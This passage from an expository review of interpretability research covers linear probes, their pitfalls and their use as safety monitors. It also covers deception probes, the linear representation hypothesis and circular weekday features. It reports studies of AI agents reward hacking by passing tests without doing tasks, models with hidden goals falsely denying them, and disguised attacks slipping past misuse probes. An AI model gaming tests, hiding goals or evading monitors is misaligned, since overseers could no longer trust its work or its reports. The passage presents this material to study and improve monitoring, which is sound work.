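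In one experiment, they asked Claude models to describe their stream of consciousness while suppressing part of the J-space. The models still wrote fluently, but their descriptions became detached and mechanical. The same thing happened when the models described a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The J-space seems to affect how a model writes about anyone's experience, so these results are not evidence that the model has experiences of its own. The reviewer is unsure what evidence could settle whether it does, and says the paper did little to change their view.

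## What can a classifier learn from activation vectors, and what does its success show?

A lens translates an activation vector into the vocabulary tokens that fit it best. To look for a particular concept instead, such as whether a statement is true or whether a user is preparing a cyberattack, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict that concept from activation vectors. Probes are often highly accurate, and they take little enough compute for AI companies to run them on live traffic. But their accuracy is hard to interpret, because a probe can use a vector to compute something the model itself never computed.

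### Training a probe

To build a probe for truth, researchers collect statements and label each one true or false. They run the model on every statement and save one activation vector from each run, such as the hidden state after layer 15 at the full stop. The model's own weights stay fixed. The usual probe is a logistic regression, which converts a vector $h$ into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

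The probe computes a score by taking the dot product of the activation vector with its weights $w$ and adding a constant $b$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts this score to a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 3 becomes 0.95. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The researchers then test the probe on new statements, ideally including some on other topics or in other sentence forms.

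A simpler probe needs no optimisation. Its weights are the average vector of the true statements minus the average vector of the false ones. Suppose a model has a width of two, and the data consist of four statements:

| Statement | Vector | Score with (2, 0) | Score with (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, short | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| True, long | (4, 2) | 8 | 2 |
| False, short | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
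| False, long | (2, 2) | 4 | 0 |

The true statements average (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 1), so the difference of means is (2, 0). The threshold is 4, the score of the point halfway between the averages, (2, 1). The short true statement and the long false one both score exactly 4, so this probe can't distinguish them. A logistic regression with a weak penalty would find a direction close to (1, −1), which separates both true statements from both false ones.

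Unlike the logistic regression, the difference of means still captures how this toy model encodes truth. Changing a false statement into a true one adds (2, 0) at either length. Length adds (2, 2), which partly overlaps with that direction. The logistic regression produces (1, −1) because that direction is at a right angle to (2, 2) and therefore ignores length. It finds the direction that best separates the classes, which may differ from the direction in which the vector changes with the concept. Marks and Tegmark make this argument in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). In their experiments, the difference of means classified statements about as well as logistic regression, and its directions had more influence on the model's output.

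Matched pairs of examples help because subtracting one from the other cancels whatever the pair shares, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The direction that logistic regression finds also depends on the strength of the penalty. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) leaves logistic regression out of its main analysis for this reason, although the probe's training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 at every strength tried. Many directions can separate the same data, so an accurate probe doesn't identify a unique direction for a concept.

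### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Probes often work better on middle layers than on the last layer, even though the last layer has had the most processing. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared all the layers of several models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last one, and the average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points.

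They attribute this to the last layers specialising in predicting the next token. They measured how widely the vectors within a prompt spread over different directions. In Pythia, this spread drops sharply in the middle layers, which they interpret as the model discarding low-level detail while keeping the general content. BERT, an older model that reads a whole sentence at once, has no such pronounced drop. An image model that predicts the next patch of a picture also does best in its middle layers, whereas four image models trained in other ways keep improving up to the last layer. So the pattern seems to come from predicting a sequence piece by piece, not from language.

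The best layer depends on the concept, and accuracy on the training topic may not reveal which layer that is. A common measure of accuracy is AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for chance and 0 for a fully reversed ranking. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of those statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements higher than true ones. This would happen if early layers encoded whether words such as "Paris" and "France" belong together, regardless of any "not". Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

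Trying every layer and reporting the best test score makes a probe look better than it is. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this by using only the training data to choose the layer.

A text also has one vector per token, and the probe has to combine them into one score. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares several ways to do this, including taking only the last token, averaging over all tokens, and taking the maximum. (It also tests probes on the outputs of sparse autoencoders.) An attention probe learns which tokens to emphasise. It has two weight vectors, $q$ and $v$. A softmax over the values $q \cdot h_i$ gives each token a weight $a_i$, and the probe averages the token scores $v \cdot h_i$ with these weights:

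$$\text{score} = \sum_i a_i\,(v \cdot h_i)$$

How a probe combines token scores matters most for long texts. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which ten belong to a harmful request and score 5 each, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.94, so a probe that averages would classify the prompt as harmless. A probe that takes the maximum, 5, would flag it, but can also flag a long harmless prompt by mistake, because a long prompt has many chances to contain one token with a stray high score.

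### Can a probe learn the task by itself?

A probe that correctly labels each word's part of speech might be reading a grammatical category that the model has computed, or it might just be identifying the word and have memorised that "dog" is usually a noun. To distinguish the two, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each distinct word a random tag from the same 45 part-of-speech tags. For example, "dog" might be tagged as an adverb everywhere it appears. No model organises its vectors by these random tags, so a probe can only predict them by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

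"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" trains classifiers, called probes, on vectors from ELMo, a recurrent language model that predates most transformers. The "MLP" probes have a layer of neurons between the vector and the output. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
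| MLP, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP is as accurate as the linear probe on the real task, but it can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They may be more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

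The method assumes that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this because, if it were true, the probe should be able to learn the random tags from any vectors. In practice, the probe can learn them only if the vectors make the words identifiable, so selectivity depends on both the probe and the vectors.

A control task has to test for the shortcut a probe could use, which isn't always word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning help it solve a task when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better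 on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so the probes detect more than position.

### Almost all of the prompt is in the vector

Hewitt and Liang noted that if a vector preserves everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn *any* task from it. Transformers almost always meet this condition. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, different prompts give different final hidden states at the last position. A function that never gives the same output for two different inputs is called injective.

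The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. Transformers consist of very smooth (real-analytic) operations, so this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. It can't be zero for all weights, because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same vector. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that this probability stays zero after any finite number of ordinary gradient descent steps.

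They then looked for exceptions in real models and found no two identical vectors in about five billion comparisons between 100,000 prompts. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, far above the 0.000001 threshold for calling two vectors identical.

They also recovered prompts from hidden states with an algorithm, SIPIT, that uses the states at all positions in one layer. Since the state at the first position depends only on the first token, the algorithm tries tokens there until one reproduces the recorded vector, then moves to the second position. On GPT-2 Small it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, averaging 28 seconds for 20 tokens. The theorem implies that the last vector alone also determines the prompt, but they give no efficient way to recover the prompt from it. The result covers only inputs made of real tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models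 for Language* (2026) explains that transformers are not invertible for arbitrary numerical inputs.

A vector can identify a prompt uniquely without making its properties easy to read. A barcode identifies a book, but nobody can tell from the bars whether the book has a sad ending. They could look it up in a long enough list of barcodes and endings, and a powerful probe can do something similar. The theorem implies that if the text determines a concept, the vector does too, so the existence of some classifier that recovers the concept shows nothing about how the model organises it. A probe's failure also doesn't show that the information is missing.

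### When a probe result is informative

A probe's success is better evidence about the model when the probe is simple or needs few training examples. A linear probe can only add up weighted entries, so the model must have done most of the computation needed to make the concept readable. Hewitt and Liang found that smaller training sets made their part-of-speech probes more selective, because the real tags take fewer examples to learn than the random ones.

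But even a simple probe may only be detecting particular words in the prompt. If every harmful prompt in a dataset contains "exploit" and no harmless prompt does, a classifier can separate them without using the model's activations. Researchers therefore train a second classifier on the text alone for comparison. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses word counts, word pairs, short character sequences and prompt length for this. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe's success as evidence about the model's internals only if the probe outperforms both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label.

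Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this comparison into a scale. The floor is the best score achievable from simple features of the input, and the ceiling is the best score achievable from the whole input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg calculated floors for several well-known results. Two of them concern Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, where placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. The floor for these two is based on who placed each disc, ignoring flips. The New York scores are R², the share of the variation in coordinates that the probe explains, and all other scores are accuracies.

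| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |
| A user's age, gender, education or social class | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of translations, after training on comparisons of numbers | 0.49 | 0.97 |

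A probe predicts user attributes with an accuracy of 0.94, but the wording of the conversations predicts them almost as well. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal those attributes, so the result can't settle whether the model represents its users. The choice of labels also matters. In the Othello rows, a linear probe can read the board's state when the pieces are labeled relative to the player whose turn it is, but not when they are labeled black and white.

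The truth result is the strongest in the table because the wording of number comparisons doesn't help classify Spanish translations. More generally, testing on different data removes many accidental cues. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a classifier based on word statistics did much worse than an attention probe on datasets that differed from the synthetic training data.

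A baseline text classifier must be given the same text as the model. In *Why2Speak*, the classifier was given only the prompt. The paper reports that probes for a model's decision to intervene only modestly beat this classifier before the model reasons, but clearly beat it afterwards. This suggests that the decision forms during the reasoning, but the later vectors could also reflect the written reasoning, which may state the decision outright.

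Garg's scale also helps explain falling scores. In an experiment with small transformers that combine the results of several studies, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on noisier data. The ceiling fell too, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered almost the same share of the headroom. The score fell because the data was less informative, not because the model's vectors were worse. For most language data, however, nobody knows the ceiling, and a better text classifier could always raise the floor.

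Passing all these tests would show that the model has made a concept easy to read from its activations. Finding out whether the model uses that concept requires interventions.

### Probes as monitors

A probe used for monitoring only has to be right often enough, even if it explains nothing about the model. The alternative is for a second language model to read every conversation, which can double the cost. A probe is less expensive because it reuses vectors that the first model has already computed.

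A high AUROC is not enough for monitoring, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful. A probe that catches 90% of them and has a false-alarm rate of 1% will flag 900 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Monitors therefore need very low false-alarm rates, and a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful requests at those rates. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%.

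Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) shows how much a probe's performance depends on the way it combines tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts. The long test prompts had up to a million tokens, mostly ordinary code, with a harmful request inserted in some. For another test, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to disguise attacks as part of a story.

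| Classifier | Missed: long attacks | Missed: attacks over several turns | Missed: disguised attacks | False alarms on long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% | 0.0% |
| Maximum over tokens | 0.4% | 30.50% | 44.78% | 7.76% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% | 1.23% |
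| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% | 0.7% |

Averaging fails almost completely on long attacks, as in the 1,000-token example, and taking the maximum raises too many false alarms. As a compromise, the rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest one. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but cost 22 times as much.

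Kramár and colleagues also combined the two kinds of monitor, so that the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model. The combination had a lower overall error than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. But the disguised attacks got past the rolling attention probe 42% of the time, and the researchers don't claim that their methods stop attackers who adapt.

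A newer system monitors the model's answers as well as the requests. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. The probe has only about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory that it updates at every token. It was trained on more than a million labelled passages, so it can learn to flag a harmful request and then stop flagging when the model refuses. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3 reading the text. Running the probe on an extra graphics processor slowed Beam's text generation by only 0.6%.

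These figures may be somewhat optimistic because the language model that labelled the passages left out those it could not label clearly, which are likely to be the hardest. The researchers also replayed attacks developed against Beam, and the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, people who could see the probe's reactions might find ways around it.

Other monitors are meant to detect misbehaviour by the model itself. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire studied agents that pass a test without doing the intended task, for example by copying a remembered solution. It found that Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max did this in 50 to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Goodfire took a difference of means over simple synthetic code examples and obtained a direction that accompanies this behaviour. It reports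 that its probes catch cases missed by monitors that read the model's reasoning, and that the probes generalise well beyond their training data.

Goodfire checked what the direction means by looking for the internet texts that activate it most. One describes manufacturers who design processors to do well on speed tests, and another describes an AI system that cheated by hiding information in an image. These texts make it less likely that the direction tracks an accidental cue in the code examples. But they discuss cheating, so the direction could also respond when a model is only reading or thinking about the subject, and this evidence therefore doesn't support the word "know" in the title.

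### Probes for lies

Deception is harder to probe for than cyber misuse, because the label depends on what the model believes. Researchers usually create examples by telling a model to lie, so a probe may learn to recognise the instruction rather than the lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most probes separated the characters' false answers from a normal assistant's true ones, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B.

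But in that test, the system prompt alone reveals the label. When the researchers placed both answers after the flat-earther's system prompt, some probes fell below chance. One that uses the question "Did you lie?" dropped from 0.901 to 0.328. These probes may be detecting what the character believes. Von Klinski and colleagues count this as a failure because a user would receive the same misinformation whether or not the character believes it, but the probes would be correct under another definition of lying.

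Failure on another of their tests is harder to excuse. They asked a model for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, and compared the right answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the requested ones, "[11]". All the earlier probes ranked such wrong answers above the right ones, except for one whose scores were also reversed on other tests. The rest had apparently learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. Even a probe trained on almost 130,000 responses had an AUROC of just 0.032. Adding examples in which the system prompt demands a false answer helped, because honesty then no longer coincided with obedience. The resulting linear probe scored 1.000 on this test and 0.976 on the characters. Other confounders probably remain, since on Gemma 4 an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the paper's confounder tests but only 0.171 on the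 characters.

False alarms have similar causes. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in research on misaligned AI, reports that deception probes often flag sarcasm, actors rehearsing a scene, and translations of someone else's lie.

The vectors can contain the relevant information even when a probe fails in this way. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on one about deliberately poor performance. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves scored between 0.869 and 0.950, even when limited to the 100 directions along which the role-play vectors vary most. The role-play probe transferred much better when it was limited to 8 to 15 of these directions,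 but Yoo and Skapars needed labelled examples from the new dataset to choose them. They also tried choosing without those labels, by having a language model judge from example texts which directions looked general. This raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the second insider-trading dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on the poor-performance dataset. So a direction that works on the new data exists, but the training data aren't enough to identify it.

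Training on more varied data may help a probe detect more kinds of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary factual statements, but training on all the datasets together gave good results on each. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) took this approach furthest, with 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood. In most of those, the text itself reveals the lie, as when an assistant misreports an earlier result. The probes combine activations from several layers and many tokens. To test a transcript, the researchers add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

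On agents told to pursue a hidden side task, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor reading the agents' actions. Another test is more interesting for the study of models. Two models with different hidden goals deny, in the same words, having a particular goal that only one of them has. A probe distinguished the false denial from the true one with an AUROC of 99.5%. No text-only baseline can do this, so the probe must be using something specific to each model.

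However, the probe may not find more than the model's output already contains. Hollinsworth and colleagues also measured the probability the model assigned to admitting the lie. Across eight models with hidden goals, this probability had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe.

The probe also depends on what the model believes at that moment. One of the eight models steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaves normally with users on a free plan. When asked about this goal in business conversations, the model denied having it, and the probe caught 94% of these denials with a 2% false-alarm rate. The probe caught only 2% of the same denials in conversations with free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's "free" persona in some sense believes it has no such goal. If so, an audit that never triggers the business persona would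 miss the goal.

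## Are concepts directions in activation space?

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode concepts, such as whether a text is in French or whether a person is male or female, as directions in activation space. It generalizes from the success of linear probes. If the hypothesis is true, researchers can use simple arithmetic to find out what a vector encodes and to change it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted about 600 papers that had used the term by the end of 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method and don't test it.

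The idea that concepts are directions comes from word vectors. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of a recurrent network, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". How often such analogies hold depends heavily on the test. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one collection but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

### Three versions of the hypothesis

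Park, Choe and Veitch point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023) that researchers use "linear representation" for at least three claims. In the subspace version, the differences between paired words are parallel, so the step from "king" to "queen" has the same direction as the step from "man" to "woman". In the measurement version, a dot product with a fixed vector gives the log-odds of the concept, as in a linear probe. In the intervention version, adding a fixed vector changes the concept without changing other concepts.

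At the last layer, the softmax formula connects the three versions. As shown earlier, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are $h \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})$, where $h$ is the final hidden state and the two $u$ vectors are rows of the unembedding matrix.

Suppose the subspace version holds, so that for every male–female pair, the female word's row minus the male word's row is a positive multiple of the same vector $g$. Then $h \cdot g$ gives the log-odds of the female word over the male word for every pair, up to a scale factor that depends on the pair, so we can read the concept from $h$ with a dot product. Adding a vector $v$ to $h$ changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by $v \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})$. Any $v$ with a positive dot product with $g$ therefore makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", and "woman" more likely relative to "man".

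However, many such vectors also change other concepts, and $g$ itself may be one of them. Suppose a model has a width of two and these four rows:

| Token | Row of the unembedding |
|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) |
| queen | (1, 0) |
| King | (1, 1) |
| Queen | (2, 1) |

Going from male to female adds (1, 0), and capitalising adds (1, 1). If we add (1, 0) to $h$, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and of "King" over "king" both rise by 1. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 without affecting capitalisation. So in this model we read gender with (1, 0) and change it with (1, −1).

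### The causal inner product

In the toy model, (1, 0) and (1, 1) are not at right angles, even though gender and capitalisation can vary independently. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and English-or-French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English-or-French and English-or-Russian are not.

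Park and colleagues looked for an inner product, a generalised dot product, that puts all causally separable concepts at right angles. Training gives no reason to prefer the ordinary one. If one multiplies every row of the unembedding by an invertible matrix and every final hidden state by the inverse of its transpose, all the logits stay the same, but the angles between rows change. The inner product they chose uses the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, which describes how the entries vary together across the vocabulary:

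$$\langle g, g' \rangle_C = g^\top\, \text{Cov}(u)^{-1} g'$$

The same matrix converts the vector $g$ for reading a concept into a vector $v$ for changing it, $v = \text{Cov}(u)^{-1} g$. For the four tokens above, the covariance matrix has the rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25). Its inverse turns (1, 0) into (4, −4), which is a multiple of (1, −1), as required.

This assumes that, for a token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, knowing one concept's value does not help predict the value of a separable concept. The proof needs only that the two values are uncorrelated. The assumption holds in the toy model because each combination of gender and capitalisation occurs once. If we added several capitalised female names and no male ones, the formula would no longer give an exact multiple of (1, −1). The assumption also leaves one free scale factor per dimension. Park and colleagues had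 no principle for choosing these factors and set them all to 1.

A test of the theory on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 used word pairs for 27 concepts, including verb forms, translations and capitalisation. For 26 of them, the difference between each pair's vectors lined up with the average difference for the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts. The direction from French to Spanish, computed from word pairs alone, also distinguished French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male–female direction did not.

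To test intervention, they added the male-to-female vector to the final hidden state after "Long live the". This changed the model's top prediction from "king" to "Queen" at a strength of 0.1 and to "queen" at 0.2. At 0.3, "king" was no longer among the top five predictions. In a set of similar contexts, the log-odds of "King" over "king" hardly changed.

The angles are weaker evidence. Most pairs of concepts were close to perpendicular under the causal inner product, as the theory predicts for separable concepts. But random vectors are also nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lee and colleagues also cite work showing that rescaling by the covariance can produce this result for concepts that are not separable. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum post, reports this geometry almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't occur. This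 criticism doesn't affect the parallel differences.

Word pairs also don't exist for every concept. For example, "is about an animal" has no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) extends the theory to such concepts and estimates vectors for more than 900 of them in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

### Why training might produce directions

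*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives two explanations for why next-token training makes the differences parallel. It uses a simplified picture of language in which a set of yes-or-no concepts determines each token. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is about royalty, but leaves open whether that word is "king" or "queen".

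One explanation is that the model has learned the same odds of female over male for every word pair in all contexts that leave gender open. In that case, $h \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})$ equals $h \cdot (u_{\text{woman}} - u_{\text{man}})$ for each of these contexts' hidden states. Two vectors with the same dot product with every $h$ in a set can differ only by a vector at right angles to all of them. The two differences are therefore identical within the part of the space that these hidden states span. The condition holds if all concepts are statistically independent, but Jiang and colleagues admit that it is restrictive.

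The other explanation applies when the context makes gender clear. If the text is clearly about a woman, the next word should almost never be "king" or "man". Training therefore keeps pushing every female-minus-male difference towards a large positive dot product with the hidden states of female contexts and a large negative one with those of male contexts. Every word pair poses the same classification problem, so gradient descent approaches the same direction for each. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosines between the differences approach 1 for a simplified loss with one context of each kind and fixed hidden states.

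Both results are theorems about the simplified picture, which has no transformer layers and gives each context a vector that training can set freely. The evidence that real models have roughly parallel differences comes from observation, not from these theorems. In simulations, Jiang and colleagues also observed linear structure when the concepts depended on each other in random ways, a case the first theorem doesn't cover.

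*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a further theorem about models whose probabilities match on every text. Under certain conditions, if one of these models has a given linear property, they all do. Linearity would then follow from what a model predicts rather than being an accident of one training run, but the theorem doesn't establish which properties are linear.

The results of Park and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues apply only to the last layer, because they start from the softmax formula. Lee and colleagues point out that the experimental evidence is usually strongest in the middle layers, where probes often do best. Interventions for sentiment, political perspective and truthfulness also tend to work best there, and in one 28-layer model the best layer was the 15th. Nobody has yet explained why the middle layers should be more linear than the last one.

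### Relations as linear maps

Many things a model knows are relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. Valer and colleagues study relational linearity, which holds if a linear map can predict a model's answer to a fixed question from the vector for the text alone. For the relation "plays the", such a map would take the vector for "Miles Davis" and give "trumpet". Formally, if $h(s)$ is the hidden state for the text $s$ without the question $q$, there must be a vector $w_y$ and a constant $b_y$ for each possible answer $y$ such that

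$$p(y \mid s, q) = \frac{\exp(w_y \cdot h(s) + b_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(w_{y'} \cdot h(s) + b_{y'})}$$

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with four questions, about a sentence's language, tense, subjectivity and truth. They ran each model with and without the question, then trained a linear probe to predict the model's answers from the vectors produced without the question. The probe learns what the model would answer, whether or not that answer is correct. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which is lowered by both misses and false alarms and is 1 for perfect agreement.

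For tense and truth, the score was above 0.90 in both models. For language, it was 0.98 in Llama but 0.62 in Gemma. In Gemma, the probabilities matched less well than the top answers. The KL divergence for tense in the last layer was about 0.23 in Gemma, compared with 0.02 in Llama. On subjectivity, Gemma gave nearly the same answer to everything, so the test was uninformative. Llama's answers on subjectivity were slightly less accurate than always guessing the most common label, yet the probe reproduced them with a score of 0.88, so a concept can be linear in a model even when the model's answers about it are often wrong.

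Language and tense were already easy to read in early layers, while truth and subjectivity were easiest to read in the middle layers. Rewording the questions made little difference in Llama and more in Gemma, where asking about the language in Spanish or Italian lowered the scores by 12.5 points on average. The control shuffled the vectors among the texts. It did not include a classifier that reads the text itself, so words such as "yesterday" may account for part of the result on tense.

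Whether a model stores facts about the world linearly seems to depend on its training data. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and others on GPT-J and OLMo-7B, in which linear maps worked for relations whose two parts often appear together in the training text, such as countries and capitals, but failed for rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work found that models learn both kinds well, so a model can evidently learn a fact without storing it linearly.

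### Days of the week on a circle

Concepts whose activations form a shape are the clearest counterexamples to the idea that every concept is a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week form a circle in calendar order, as do those for the months.

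One direction isn't enough to represent the seven days of the week if they are evenly spaced, in order, around a circle. On a circle of radius 1 with Monday at (1, 0), the dot product with the Monday vector is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. The Monday direction therefore can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday without a second direction. Nor does any fixed vector move every day to the next, since the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78) but the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87).

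A plane might hold two separate concepts, so a two-dimensional encoding isn't necessarily a counterexample. Engels and colleagues therefore call a multi-dimensional encoding irreducible only if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they varied independently, but position on a circle is irreducible because its horizontal and vertical coordinates constrain each other. Real data fit such definitions only approximately, so the researchers scored 1,000 candidate groups of directions in GPT-2 by how close they came to being irreducible. The groups for days, months and years of the 20th century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

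They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 failed at both, although it has the circles. In Mistral and Llama, the researchers moved the hidden state at the day's token to another day's point on the circle and set everything else in the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole vector from a prompt with the other day. When they tried points all over the plane, the point's angle largely determined which day Mistral named.

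The circle is therefore enough for these models to identify which day the question is about, but they may not use it to calculate. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work by Feucht and others, who found that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the positions between two days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" moves the vector a little towards Tuesday, as if the circle encoded continuous time. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues saw the same kind of shift with clock times, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. When they moved the day's vector halfway to the next or previous day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday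 at around", the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the vector the same distance in a direction outside the circle that does track the time changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

Uncertainty between two days doesn't produce vectors between them on the circle either. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vectors moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed near the line for one of the two days. When the researchers moved the vector steadily around the circle at layer 2, the model's later computation hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days.

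This evidence suggests that the weekdays form seven separate points in a circular order, which is a narrower claim than that they form a continuous circle. Even so, this arrangement is not a single direction. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays may be an unusual case because there are only seven and each has its own token.

### Character counts on a curve

A quantity with many values is a better test of continuity. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model must track the number of characters in the current line, although it receives only tokens.

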